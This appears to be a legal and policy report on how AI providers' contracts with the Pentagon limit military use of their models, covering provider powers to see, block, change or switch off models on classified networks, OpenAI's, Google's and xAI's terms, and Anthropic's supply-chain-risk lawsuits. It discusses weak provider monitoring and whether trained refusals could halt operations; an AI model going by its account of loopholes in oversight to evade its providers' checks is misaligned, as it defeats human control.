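Anthropic's lack of detailed knowledge also weakens some of its reassurances. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the company's usage limits had obstructed a military operation. The company also said that, outside the dispute over those limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic would have learned of an obstruction or a serious error only if someone chose to report it.

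In one case, someone at Anthropic apparently did ask about a particular operation. Michael complained in his memo that the company's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a vendor that supplies software for military operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, Amodei had told officials that Anthropic had no objection.

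The court's order does not name the operation or mention Venezuela, so it is not evidence that the military used Claude in its January 2026 operation there, or that the executive's comment was about that operation. For provider visibility, which operation it was matters less than how Anthropic raised the subject. Anthropic had no usage records of its own to consult when it spoke to a contractor, and the Pentagon then cited the conversation as a reason to distrust the company. Other providers now have a reason to avoid asking similar questions.

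### Powers by provider

The table covers copies of each company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. "Not public" means there is no public evidence on whether the provider has the power.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See requests | No access to prompts or risk scores | Says it can verify its limits; who reads the alerts is not public | Not public; might see some system logs if it runs the cloud | Not public |
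| Block a request | No; refusals trained in before delivery still work | Says it controls the safety stack; whether the Pentagon can overrule a block is not public | Not public | Not public |
| Change the model | Only by supplying a replacement that the Pentagon accepts | Says it can update classifiers; terms for replacing the model are not public | Not public | Not public |
| Switch it off | No remote means; could stop supplying new versions | Says it may end the contract after a breach; any technical means is not public | Not public | Not public |
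| Main evidence | Sworn statements that the government did not rebut | The company's own description; the contract's oversight section is blacked out | Product documents; classified contract not released | Classified contract not released |

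## What the contracts allow and forbid

Providers can see little of what officials do with a model on a classified network, so what the Pentagon has promised in writing matters a lot. Its contracts with AI companies can either list forbidden uses or include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic wanted a contract that forbade mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its talks with the Pentagon broke down over those restrictions.

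The Pentagon made the second kind its standard in January 2026. In a strategy memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads that phrase as covering filters and trained refusals as well as written rules. She adds that the General Services Administration has proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies.

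Suppliers often restrict how the government uses their products, though some commentators treated Anthropic's demand as an extraordinary intrusion. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that agencies usually buy commercial software on the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy. The Pentagon made the July 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as "other transactions", agreements outside the main federal purchasing rules. The two sides negotiate the terms of such agreements, so they can legally include or omit usage restrictions.

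### The case for each kind

The best argument for an any-lawful-use clause is that a company should not set military policy. Congress makes the law and voters choose the president, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company, who can rewrite a usage policy whenever they like. If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer's options would depend on which model she had. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work.

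Even some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". She was referring both to the guardrails companies put on a state's military use of their models and to the targeting recommendations those models make.

The best argument for a list is that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous authors who consulted a national security lawyer, applies this to surveillance. Agencies can already buy large collections of personal data, and the cost of having staff read it all was people's main protection. A model could read every message in a database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and an any-lawful-use clause would allow this unless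 the law forbids it.

A company that refuses to sell its model for one purpose also isn't giving orders to anyone, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. This argument was weak when Claude was almost the only model in use on classified networks. It is stronger now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, but it fails if they all have to accept the same clause.

Tillipman doubts that either kind of contract is a good way to govern surveillance and weapons. Contracts bind only their signatories, and officials and executives can amend them without public debate. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. Until they do, the practical difference between the two kinds of contract is who decides doubtful cases. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first, and often they are the only ones who do.

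### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI has published parts of its February 2026 agreement and describes the result as three "red lines". The contract clauses behind these unconditional red lines have conditions.

| OpenAI's red line | What the published clauses forbid | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information; since March, also intentional domestic surveillance | Both bans refer to existing law |
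| No directing of autonomous weapons | Directing them "independently" | Applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over high-stakes decisions from people | Applies only where the same rules require a person's approval |

The published text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon decides what its operations require and could probably write the protocols too.

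If a model chooses targets and an officer approves each one after a 20-second look, the Pentagon could argue that the model did not direct the weapon "independently", because a person made the final decision. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) warns about human review that exists "in name only", citing Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target.

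The condition about human control narrows the ban further. The Pentagon's main policy on this subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As a guest post on Astral Codex Ten points out, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a rule requiring some human judgment does not require human control. The clause may therefore add little to what the Pentagon had already forbidden itself.

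In ordinary English, a surveillance programme with a written purpose and a supervisor is not **"unconstrained"**, even if it covers millions of people. OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters gave the word a much broader meaning in a statement to The Verge, reproduced by TechYes. She said the Pentagon could not use the system to collect or analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". If the Pentagon reads the word the same way, the ban is strong. But Waters was speaking only for OpenAI, and the clause ends with the words "as consistent with these authorities", which refer back to existing surveillance law.

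**Intentional surveillance.** After heavy criticism, OpenAI announced on 2 March that two sentences would be added to its Pentagon contract. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The first sentence says the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the use of commercially bought personal information.

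The mention of bought data is the strongest part of the published terms because it covers something the Pentagon has long considered lawful. However, intelligence agencies often call the collection of Americans' data "incidental" when foreigners are the official target, even if they know in advance that they will collect it. A former Pentagon official who worked on AI called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. To close the gap, Tillipman suggests that the contract either define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results or require special handling whenever such results appear.

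She also questions the opening words of the first sentence, "Consistent with applicable laws". They could reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the structure of the published text means that the Pentagon's interpretation of the law would govern.

The contract language OpenAI quotes does not include the exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that receives some of its funding from Anthropic. Laperruque asks whether, even if the exclusion is binding, an excluded agency could have another part of the Pentagon run a request for it or get access through a joint task force.

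### An example: bought location data

US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if 1 per cent of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans. The purchase may have been legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that current law does not prohibit buying massive amounts of data and having AI analyse it. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking such purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and no independent court has ruled on them.

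OpenAI and the Pentagon may have understood the law differently. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept showed this was wrong, at least in the Pentagon's view. A declassified 2022 intelligence report described such purchases, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had approved its use of Americans' bought location data. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, they may have thought that "all lawful purposes" already excluded this practice.

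If Special Operations Command now wanted to analyse similar data with OpenAI's model, the exclusion of intelligence agencies probably would not prevent this, because the command is not an intelligence agency. The table applies the published terms to four invented requests.

| Request | Reading closest to OpenAI's red lines | Reading open to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Find phones that visited a militant camp abroad | Allowed | Allowed |
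| Run the same search, knowing it will also find Americans' phones | Unclear; OpenAI has not explained how it treats foreseeable incidental results | Allowed, because the Americans' data are incidental |
| Trace one named American for a month | Forbidden as deliberate tracking | Forbidden, unless searching data already held falls outside the ban |
| Give every user of the app a security risk score | Forbidden as bulk analysis | Allowed, because no American was the intended target and a written purpose makes the monitoring "constrained" |

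The possible exception in the third row comes from an argument that, according to Laperruque, officials have made for more than a decade. They say "surveillance" means collecting data, so searching data the government already holds does not count. OpenAI's additions make that argument harder to make because they also mention "tracking", "monitoring" and the "use" of bought information, but the published text does not define any of these terms.

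A ban like the one Anthropic wanted would probably handle the fourth request better, since scoring every user is easier to call "mass" surveillance than "intentional" surveillance. It might not cover the third, because following one person is not mass surveillance. An explicit list of banned uses would still need to define terms such as "mass surveillance".

### Whether later changes in law loosen the terms

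OpenAI says its agreement would not loosen if the Pentagon rewrote its own policies or Congress changed the law, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Mulligan added that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the contract was signed.

In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue that OpenAI's published contract wording does not fix the law as it stood at an earlier date. A purpose is normally "lawful" if the law allows it at the time someone acts on it. Parties who want to apply the law of an earlier date can include a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements. The excerpts OpenAI published contain no such clause.

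Howard and Versweyveld also cite *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During a banking crisis, regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, but Congress later abolished that treatment. The institutions' contracts required them to follow all applicable statutes, and by Howard and Versweyveld's account, the court held that this included later statutes. But the government could still owe damages for breaking its promise.

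Cases like *Winstar* are less decisive here than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. In those cases, a new law took away something the government had promised. OpenAI is concerned that a new law or policy might permit more than before, but the Pentagon could promise to do less than the law permits, as customers do whenever they accept a usage policy. The harder problem for OpenAI is that its published text does not clearly include such a promise.

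The best evidence for OpenAI's claim is the date beside Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023. Tillipman considers this limited support, and inconclusive without the rest of the contract. The date appears only in the sentence on testing AI for autonomous weapons, while the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Years appear beside the surveillance statutes, as in "FISA Act of 1978", but they only identify when Congress passed the original laws.

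The claim may be tested in practice. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September. OpenAI can cite the 2023 date if the new directive weakens the testing rules, but the published text gives the company much less to rely on if the directive weakens the rules on human judgment.

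### Google's and xAI's terms

Google's classified agreement of April 2026 is known mainly from a report by the news site The Information. Reuters repeated the reported wording in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post but could not verify it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) does cite a source who confirmed that the agreement allows "all lawful use".

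According to The Information's report, Google's agreement describes the system as not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and states that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March additions, and a court could read it as a shared expectation rather than a duty. It is unclear whether the human oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it also applies to surveillance, Google's terms would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as people supervised it. Google's wording is more specific than OpenAI's in mentioning "target selection".

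Two other reported terms favour the Pentagon. Google gets no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over the equivalent controls. If the report is right, Google has no clear contractual ban and cannot insist on keeping its filters. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson who described the arrangement more generally, as access to commercial models with "industry-standard practices and terms".

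Some Google employees objected to these terms in particular. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had drafted a 25-page alternative with contract language and oversight mechanisms. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls that he sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that they never got back to him. Turner learned of the signed deal from a Signal group at 11:45 one night and left the company on 9 June. He had publicly dismissed the reported limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", and his essay also relies on press reports for the terms.

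René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Google's Android platform, resigned around the same time (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In his farewell note, he called his departure "unavoidable" after the deal and objected to "any lawful purpose", according to Business Today (2026). In it he also accused management of abandoning its climate goals.

There is no public sign that these objections changed the contract. Employee protests led Google to give up its work on Project Maven in 2018, but this time management told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Employees have less leverage now, according to Fortune (2026), because Google can point out that its competitors accepted similar terms and can argue that refusing would carry legal and business risks.

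Even less is known about xAI's agreement. A defence official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed a classified agreement, and *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the wording. Altman predicted to his staff that a competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want," but his prediction about a rival is not evidence of what xAI signed.

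### The redacted oversight section

The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's document of 27 February 2026. Biddle reports that the papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not include those companies' classified agreements.

None of the clauses OpenAI published appears to come from the blacked-out section. When a member of the public pressed Mulligan for more of the contract, she replied that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could clear up what the agreement means.

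### What a provider can do about a breach

Suppose OpenAI discovers that a military command has given every user of the prayer app a risk score, and believes this breaks the contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, and it might also claim compensation. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that this is one advantage of repeating legal limits in a contract. OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the Pentagon broke a promise to OpenAI.

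OpenAI's other options depend on the type of contract, which it has not named. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later, under the Contract Disputes Act. That law does not apply to agreements known as "other transactions", where a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI's classified agreement appears to be an amendment to its July 2025 award, which was an other transaction, so it is more likely that OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

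Neither route would do much for the people in the data. A dispute could take months or years, and the command would have used the scores by then. Any compensation would cover OpenAI's own loss, which might be close to nothing. Termination would not undo what had already happened, and the government might not let the company leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

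A company that supplies its model through an integrator may be in an even weaker position. Its usage limits may be in a commercial agreement with a firm such as Palantir, while the Pentagon's promises are in a separate contract with that firm. The provider might then have a claim against the integrator but not against the government.

All of this assumes that the provider finds out. OpenAI's classifiers or cleared staff might detect the risk scores, if these safeguards work as the company describes and secrecy rules let the staff tell someone who can act. No public term gives Google or xAI a right to see usage records, so they might have to rely on an official choosing to tell them or on a leak to the press.

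The June memorandum also makes it riskier for a provider to enforce its terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that military personnel depend on. Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

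The memorandum does not specify whether a filter that blocks one request counts as preventing use or degrading the system. If blocking does count, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack conflicts with the president's instructions. OpenAI signed its agreement three months before the memorandum, and neither side has announced whether the Pentagon has since asked to change the discretion term.

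## The Anthropic dispute and the two court rulings

Anthropic is the only provider that has fought the Pentagon in court over limits on the use of its model, Claude, and in 2026 two federal courts reached opposite results. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so it could lose under one and still keep Claude out under the other.

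### From the January order to the lawsuits

The dispute grew out of a plan in autumn 2025 to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It kept these partly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and because it feared that surveillance with Claude could gather more information about Americans than the user intended. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft contract language by email from December to early March.

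The main events of 2026 were these:

- On 9 January, Hegseth's any-lawful-use order turned a disagreement with one supplier into department-wide policy.
- On 24 February, he met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude.
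- On 26 February, Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.
- On 27 February, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 2 March, Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.
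- On 4 March, Anthropic received notice. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".
- On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued the 180-day removal order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion. The San Francisco court dates this order to 5 March.
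- On 9 March, Anthropic sued in both courts.

Anthropic sued before it had seen the Pentagon's full reasons. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it received a determination dated 3 March only on 19 March.

### The two supply chain laws

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Congress passed the older of the two laws in 2010 because it worried that attackers could reach military networks through the global technology industry, for example by hiding malicious code in a component. In its 2012 instructions for using that law, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

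| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 defence legislation | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and a few other officials | Heads of federal agencies |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating technology that the agency buys |
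| Main steps | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; explain this to congressional committees | Similar written findings and notice to Congress, plus notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in urgent cases |
| Court that reviews it | A federal district court, with appeal to the regional appeals court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

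A supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days from the notice to challenge the exclusion, according to Lawfare, a legal news site. The D.C. Circuit hears that challenge directly, so no trial judge examines the facts first.

Neither law lets the defence secretary bar a company from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the government. Just Security, another legal site, pointed out early in the dispute that Hegseth's public statements went well beyond his authority under section 3252. The government's lawyers later conceded in San Francisco that no statute supported this part of his order.

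### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the section 3252 case on 27 August 2026. She had sworn statements from both sides and the administrative record, the documents the Pentagon certified as the basis for its decision. She called the record "slim". Michael's four-page memo was the only analysis behind the designation, and he wrote it after Hegseth had publicly announced the result.

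Michael's memo argued that the "operational veto" he saw in Anthropic's terms met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that the definition covers covert acts such as hacking, while Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government's lawyers also argued that the company's hostile public statements, and an executive's question about one military operation, raised the risk that it would commit sabotage. Lin found nothing to support that inference and reasoned that insisting stubbornly on contract terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

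The Pentagon had also skipped steps that section 3252 and its own regulations require. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record does not show that anyone considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the required discussion of alternatives. Under the regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

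One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The government replied that Anthropic might still be a subcontractor, with its model inside another company's product. This concern is reasonable because officials often use Claude through an integrator. But Michael's memo did not mention it, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

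The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech, so the constitutional part of Lin's ruling depended on whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. The timing somewhat supports this argument, because the Pentagon acted only after the company's final refusal.

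Lin ruled that the government had not proved it. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and identified no supply chain risk. Hegseth first raised a possible designation after the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology when they announced the penalties. At oral argument, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

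Lin also gave weight to how the government treated Anthropic afterwards. Michael's "very close" email came two days after he called the company an unacceptable threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. These discussions are weaker evidence than the email, since an agency could want Anthropic's help finding software flaws without trusting its model in combat. But the government offered no evidence to explain the difference.

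Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before penalizing it. She thought Anthropic could have used that chance to correct the Pentagon's belief that the company could access a model already in use.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for five agencies on a separate claim because their steps against Claude were not clearly final. She granted Anthropic's request to cancel the designation and permanently block the penalties, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

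### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been sceptical of Anthropic since 8 April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

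The court also told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Lin had already sided with Anthropic on this factual question when she issued a temporary injunction in March, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to find the answer less important than she had. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

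On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion under section 4713, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, whether the department or its contractors used it. Its reasoning had three main parts:

- Judges should show more deference when an agency's decision depends on "assessments of national security", as CCIA quotes the opinion.
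- The law does not require bad intent. To "manipulate" a product can mean simply to arrange or control it skilfully, so the court looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".
- The danger was serious. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

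The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its views.

Both courts considered much the same justification. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court took the Pentagon's reasons largely from Michael's memo, which Lin had found so thin. The courts therefore probably reached different results more because of the wording of the laws and how far the judges deferred to the Pentagon than because of different facts.

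The majority's concern about a model failing during an operation is realistic even if Anthropic has no remote access, because an installed copy keeps its trained refusals. But every provider's models refuse some requests, so the concern would justify testing any of them carefully. It would justify singling out Anthropic only if the Pentagon had a particular reason to expect worse from Claude. The majority found that reason in the company's insistence on its restrictions.

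### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about what section 4713 means. She argued that Congress wrote it to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The list of covered acts begins with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and she thought "manipulate", at the end of the list, should refer to similar conduct. She also relied on the law's legislative history.

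Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a translation model and says in the contract that the model won't translate orders to fire on a target. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat the model as a supply chain risk, because the company controls how the product works and denies the customer a function. Henderson's reading would not allow this, because the company has hidden nothing. If a foreign spy had secretly trained the model to mistranslate those orders, all three judges would presumably call it a supply chain risk.

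The wording of section 4713 gives the majority some support. The law covers "any person", not only an adversary, and a company can extract data from its customers without hostile intent. But Henderson identified a serious problem with the majority's reading. If declining to allow something counts as denying it, a program that stops working when its licence expires also denies its user a function. Many ordinary commercial terms could then meet the definition, and suppliers' main remaining protection would be the Pentagon's own judgment about which terms were unreasonable.

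### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different designations, made under different laws. Lin had no power to review the section 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit was not hearing an appeal from her decision. Section 3252 also refers to "an adversary", so a judge could accept the majority's reading of section 4713, the 2018 law, and still agree with Lin that the Pentagon had misused section 3252.

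The table shows what each measure did and what happened to it.

| Measure | Effect | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force |
| Designation under section 3252 | Barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Struck down |
| Trump's order to all agencies | Ended use of Claude across the government | Blocked |
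| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked |

Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for commercial customers but not for Pentagon work. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco changed little on the Pentagon's classified networks, because the surviving exclusion is enough to keep Claude out.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit rejected a retaliation claim about an exclusion that Hegseth ordered on the same day and for largely the same reasons. The difference between the two laws does not explain the disagreement, because the First Amendment applies to both.

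On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law requires.

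The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In the Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. This forecast is uncertain because three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare.

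The government had separately appealed Lin's temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit does not change its position, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the dispute.

### Whether the Pentagon can exclude a provider for its limits

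Supporters of the exclusion base their case on commanders' needs. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took Hegseth's central point to be that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more detailed argument after Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

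This argument is strongest when Claude is one component of another company's product. The Pentagon could stop buying directly from Anthropic and still depend on Claude through a contractor, perhaps without knowing it. An exclusion that also covers contractors deals with this problem.

Technology companies worry about what the Pentagon could do with the same power in other negotiations. CCIA argues that the D.C. Circuit turned a law against malicious foreign espionage into a tool for pressuring suppliers over contract terms. TechNet (2026), CCIA and two other trade associations had supported Anthropic in a joint brief. Their members sell to the government and benefit from setting their own terms, but they would also have to guess which terms the Pentagon might punish. In San Francisco, trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of that damage probably came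 from Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, so it does not show what an exclusion under section 4713 alone would do.

The two sides disagree about whether the Pentagon can label Anthropic a security risk and keep it out of other contractors' Pentagon work, not about whether the Pentagon can change suppliers. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever one it wanted.

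Even the narrower power matters a great deal for oversight, because a provider's limits can restrain officials only while they use its model, and the Pentagon can switch to a company that accepts its terms. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes insisting on limits more expensive, because the provider may also lose business with contractors and damage its reputation. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might accept the Pentagon's terms before the dispute reached a court.

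### What courts can review

These cases show that judges can examine a national security decision closely. Lin compared the Pentagon's explanation with its emails, checked whether the right official had assessed the risk, and blocked an order from the president. Even the D.C. Circuit majority considered Anthropic's constitutional claims before rejecting them.

Both courts reviewed how the government treated a supplier. Neither had to decide whether officials had used Claude lawfully on a classified network, and neither examined what anyone had asked the model to do. Anthropic could not have provided that evidence, because it has no access to users' prompts.

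People affected by such use would find it hard to bring their own case. If an analyst runs someone's phone records through a model, that person will probably never learn about it, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show that they have suffered or will soon suffer an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages or was certain to do so. A plaintiff who can show an injury may still face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Criminal defendants have a better chance if prosecutors rely on the results, but they would first have to find out that a model was involved.

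Secrecy could also have made Anthropic's own case harder, but the government filed the entire administrative record publicly. Section 3252 restricts judicial review if the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons. Lawfare quotes the provision, which says that no action "under such authority" is reviewable "in any Federal court", but argues that it may protect only the decision to withhold information. A future defence secretary who kept the reasons secret could at least argue that the courts had no power to hear the challenge.

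### What the lawsuits made public

The San Francisco lawsuit produced much of the detailed public evidence about Claude Gov, including its weaker monitoring and Anthropic's lack of access after delivery. It also revealed how officials decided to exclude the company. Without it, outsiders might not have seen Michael's memo or known that he was still negotiating after he wrote it.

The government's files also show how widely civilian agencies had adopted Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]". The Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and several other agencies also cut off access within days of Trump's post.

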